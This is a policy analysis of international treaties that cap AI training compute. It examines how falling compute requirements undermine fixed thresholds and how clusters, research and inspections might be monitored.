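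| Years from now | Compute to reach today's dangerous capability | Compute to match the rival's newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 6.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |

After three years, the two levels differ by a factor of more than 1,700. By then, a government that fears being overtaken could ignore a secret run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, while one that fears the capability itself would have to worry about runs 27 times smaller.

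If the rival's training runs stop growing but its methods keep improving, the relative level stays at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Under a halt, the relative level falls, because the rival's best model is frozen at a fixed capability and each improvement in the cheat's methods reduces the compute needed to match it. The relative standard is therefore more lenient than the absolute one only while the best legal models keep improving.

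Ho and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how far a hidden programme would fall behind the frontier. On their scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods would add about 0.3 units a year with the same compute. A secret programme with a fixed stock of chips and access to everyone's methods would therefore fall behind by about 0.25 units a year, or five to six months of frontier progress. This figure is very uncertain, and their range for the effect of better methods implies a loss of anywhere from one to ten months a year.

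A large lead in compute also gives the leader time to prepare. If the leader has 100 times as much compute as a secret programme, the programme reaches the same capability 4.2 years later at *a* = 3, but only 1.1 years later at *a* = 60. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this time to build defences though, like Scher and colleagues, they doubt defence can keep up in every field.

The leader's advantage can also disappear once further improvement stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. Further improvement is worth almost nothing, so anyone can catch up. A military task might have a similar ceiling. If a model can already find every important weakness in a network, a better one adds little, and a rival that reaches the same level three years later is no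 longer meaningfully behind. In direct contests, however, a slightly better model may win nearly every time.

All this assumes that both sides learn of new methods at about the same time. A secret advance favours its owner on both measures. If a government secretly finds a method that cuts training compute tenfold, a rival that has correctly counted that government's hidden chips will still underestimate what they can do by a factor of ten.

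The same method would also make the government's declared chips more productive, and it has far more of those. With a million declared H100s, it would gain the equivalent of nine million more, which is more than anyone could smuggle. If an agreement only required notice of large runs, the government could use the method on its declared chips without breaking any rule. Its rival would know the size of each run but not how good the resulting model was. Scher and colleagues' draft would make this harder, because developers would have to hand over the code for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. To keep the method secret, a government would have to use it only at hidden sites or in very small runs, and would lose most of the benefit.

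## Can an agreement keep its threshold meaningful?

The obvious way to stop a training limit from going out of date is to keep lowering it. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty with this in mind. It bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, requires safeguards above 10<sup>21</sup>, and requires members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. Miotti expects dangerous AI to need less compute over time but doesn't say how fast the limit should fall.

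How soon the limit must fall depends on how far it started below the compute needed for a dangerous capability. If that capability takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today, as before, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could stay in place until better methods cut the requirement a thousandfold. The table shows how long each limit would last at three rates of algorithmic progress.

| Training limit | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
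|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | None | None | None |

A wide margin can therefore replace a schedule for several years. But nobody knows whether the capability takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so nobody knows how long the margin will last.

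### Smaller clusters and more buildings

Lowering the threshold in the treaty is easy, but monitors then have to look for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a capability falls by two-thirds each year, so does the size of the clusters that monitors must watch. At that rate, their cap of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would fall to about five after one year and one after two and a half.

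Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Monitors who had to find clusters a hundred times smaller would therefore have roughly 8 to 90 times as many buildings to check. If progress is threefold a year, they would have to do this in about four years. Most of the small sites probably hold ordinary servers, but inspectors would have to confirm that. The estimates also predate much of the recent building boom, and there seems to be no newer count that includes small sites.

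A cap on memory might delay some of this work. Scher and colleagues would limit each unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, to stop developers from training one large model across many small, legal clusters. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, so a cluster that can barely run one of the best open models could not train a model of that size by itself.

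Barnett thinks a memory cap might be enough to handle scattered training. If it isn't, he suggests lowering the permitted cluster size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or relying on intelligence agencies. A competent adversary might disguise the traffic, however. A memory cap also loses its value if developers learn to build small but dangerous models. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower cap on cluster size. If progress is threefold a year, halving the cap gains about seven and a half months.

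### A European study that wants a higher number

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends moving a compute threshold in the opposite direction. It proposes raising the threshold in the EU's AI Act from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and lowering it only as a last resort. The study does not represent the Commission's views.

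Erben and colleagues want a higher number because the Act's threshold has a different purpose. It is meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That standard is relative, and the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed number catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Regulators can examine only so many models, so they would use the threshold to pick out the top 10 or 20. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by various dates in 2025 and 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

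A treaty against a dangerous capability has to lower its threshold as methods improve. Two governments could therefore agree on the facts about AI progress and still want to move the threshold in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues add that a capability may become less dangerous as society builds defences against it, which would justify raising even an absolute limit.

They also question how well compute will keep tracking capability as developers rely more on post-training, distillation and inference scaling. If developers could keep improving an old model at little cost, compute thresholds would stop working. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. That is less reassuring now because Epoch AI has reported that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

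Even the compute count depends partly on how an agreement defines it. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each and combines them into one. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest contribution, 10<sup>25</sup>, rather than the total of 10<sup>26</sup>, though they acknowledge that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute. The two counts differ by a factor of ten, about as much as two years of progress at threefold per year.

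Inspectors would check a declared training compute figure by comparing two estimates, one based on the chips used and the length of the run, and the other on the number of parameters and tokens. The two generally agree to within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to enforce a limit with a wide margin, but inspectors would struggle to enforce one that fell by a quarter every few months.

Undeclared runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their large customers, that regulators keep a database of large clusters, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. But a developer who hid half of its compute would look much like one who had found a better method. Either would be worth investigating under a halt that restricts research, but the better method would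 be legal under an agreement that only requires notice of large runs. Erben and colleagues expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without new laws or international agreements.

### A technical body and two vetoes

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body can immediately change the FLOP limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous. The change expires after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves keeping it. The council's first two members are the United States and China, and either can veto the extension.

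This is fast enough for ordinary progress. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by about 9 per cent in 30 days, but could fall by two-thirds between Miotti's yearly conferences.

The vetoes are a bigger problem because, while methods are improving, leaving the threshold unchanged relaxes the limit in practice. A government that wants a looser limit can refuse to extend the emergency change, even though Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it.

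A treaty could reverse this default by lowering the limit by a set factor each year unless both governments agreed to hold it. Neither draft does this. But the parties would have to choose the factor in advance, and a poor choice would either forbid harmless models or lower the limit too slowly to cover dangerous ones.

### Testing the models themselves

Scher and colleagues would let the technical body test models from declared training runs. By comparing models trained with the same compute in different years, the body could measure progress directly, at least for legal methods. It would also look for new ways of prompting that make old models more capable. If a model showed worrying abilities during training, the body could order a pause.

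These tests would help, but Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that a score is hard to translate into a level of risk. The body would also see only the models that developers declared, not those from a hidden site.

The legal models would also be small, so the tests could miss an invention that, like the Transformer, helps most in large runs. The tests could therefore show that the limit was too high, but not that it was low enough.

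### Who would have to stop doing research?

Slowing algorithmic progress would make every other remedy last longer. Research restrictions would be valuable even if they worked imperfectly. If they cut the yearly factor of progress from 3 to 1.5, the thousandfold margin under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would last 17 years instead of about six.

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A new approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods and might arrive with little warning.

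The draft treaty restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, chip manufacturing and more efficient chips. Efficient chips are on the list partly because they make a data centre easier to hide. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general capabilities. Officials would prohibit each restricted activity or allow it under monitoring. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

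It would be hard to decide what falls under these rules. Under the draft, the methods used to build frontier models include choosing and generating training data. If better data explains much of recent progress, officials might have to restrict people whose job is cleaning up text.

Scher and colleagues estimate how many people have relevant skills.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
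| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate. It is based on a count of 2,708 names credited on major models from six developers, with an allowance for companies that don't publish credits. Governments could plausibly track the first two groups, but a ban on teaching and publishing would also affect many people in the last group.

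Each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers whose work came close to the restrictions, and to punish violations. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to tell apart from restricted research. The researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. Supervision may protect honest researchers, but a scientist in a secret state programme is unlikely to reveal it in front of her own government.

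Barnett expects that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research. A government would then be unable to prove that it had no secret programme, even if that were true. It helps somewhat that there are few leading researchers, because other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme.

Inspectors could also look for forbidden methods in training code. Under the draft, they would approve a run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP only if it used techniques on an official list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest somebody had done restricted research. This is probably the best of the checks because it doesn't depend on anyone confessing. But a government could save its new method for a hidden site, and researchers could run small experiments below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without approval. Scher and colleagues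 acknowledge that work on a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

The historical precedents are mixed. A 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen came up with it. The courts never settled whether this was constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. The United States also restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996, and strong cryptography is now in every web browser. A more encouraging example is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. AI researchers who lost their jobs under a treaty might need something similar.

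All these checks on people assume that people do the research. If AI systems can do it, Barnett thinks restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective. The list of approved techniques would remain more effective, because a new method has to appear in the training code no matter who invented it. However, the list would only work for declared runs.

Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Their draft lets people keep using existing models, including any open ones that fit on 16 chips. If one of those could do useful research, governments would have to monitor clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored. In 2026 Barnett named the race to automate AI research as one of the trends that could leave governments unable to restrict that research. Research restrictions are therefore most likely to work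 if they begin before developers release an open model that can do useful research on so few chips.

### Can deadlines tighten?

Scher and colleagues would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days. They think the five days might have to be shortened further. A government would also have to open a suspected site within 24 hours after the Executive Council called for an inspection.

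Deadlines for answering complaints are already short compared with Gan's shrinking response window, which is measured in months, so tightening them would save little time. Governments can't make monitors find a hidden site in six months instead of ten by setting a deadline.

The 24 hours also begin only once the council has approved the inspection by consensus. Since the United States and China both sit on the council, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could then resort to the draft's "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The council would review these actions afterwards. Under the draft, however, governments should try sanctions and similar measures first, except in emergencies.

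It would be safer to let each government demand a few inspections a year without the other's consent. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country, so this need not lead to constant searches.

### Keeping a promise of warning up to date

An agreement like Daley's, which requires notice of large training runs, is easier to maintain because its parties mainly fear surprise, so its threshold can rise with the frontier. Erben and colleagues discuss setting a threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Grok 4's estimated training compute, that would be 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. Developers would still have to report only a manageable number of runs as the largest ones grew.

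Erben and colleagues note that developers could disclose information strategically to influence the threshold, and that the threshold might miss gains in efficiency. The second problem could be serious, since Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with so little compute that its developer would not have had to give notice. To prevent surprises, the threshold should follow the size of the smallest training run that can match the frontier, which may fall even while the largest runs grow.

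Notice would not come very early, either. Erben and colleagues think developers can't be reasonably certain that a run will cross a threshold until one to three weeks before the main training begins. Training then typically takes two to six months, so the other side would have two to seven months' notice before the model was finished. That may be enough time to prepare for a known rival's next model, but the agreement would still let the rival build it.

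### Who decides that the number is out of date?

Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, argues that evidence can narrow the range of reasonable standards but that governments have to choose how much risk to tolerate. Erben and colleagues similarly find questions about thresholds hard to answer "from a purely scientific perspective", because the answers depend on what the regulation is for.

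Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. To keep pace for three years, a limit that began at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or to 10<sup>21</sup> if they became ten times as efficient. A government could find respectable researchers to support either number. A technical body could narrow the gap with its own tests, but somebody would still have to decide whether to plan for the likely rate or the worst plausible one. American agencies faced a similar choice in 1987, when they split evenly over the size of Soviet nuclear tests and the president settled the dispute.

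Daley also warns that each revision gives opponents another chance to reopen the bargain, which is a serious objection to yearly reviews. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political influence and the public to become more dependent on AI, so opposition may grow with each review. A government could also hold up a needed reduction to win a concession on something else.

Arms control offers some support for leaving an agreement's text unchanged. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it since it entered into force in 1970, and have adapted it through review conferences instead. But the compute needed for a given AI capability might fall by two-thirds every year, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall at that rate.

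Whether to renegotiate the limit depends on how much margin it has left. With a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and some success at slowing research, governments could reasonably leave it unchanged for several years and avoid renegotiating it every year. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> might need revision almost as soon as they signed it. An automatic reduction would suit the limits in between, because the parties would negotiate the rate only once, and neither government could later stop the reductions without the other's consent. They would still need an emergency procedure for a discovery as large as the Transformer, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either government could let the emergency limit lapse after 30 days.
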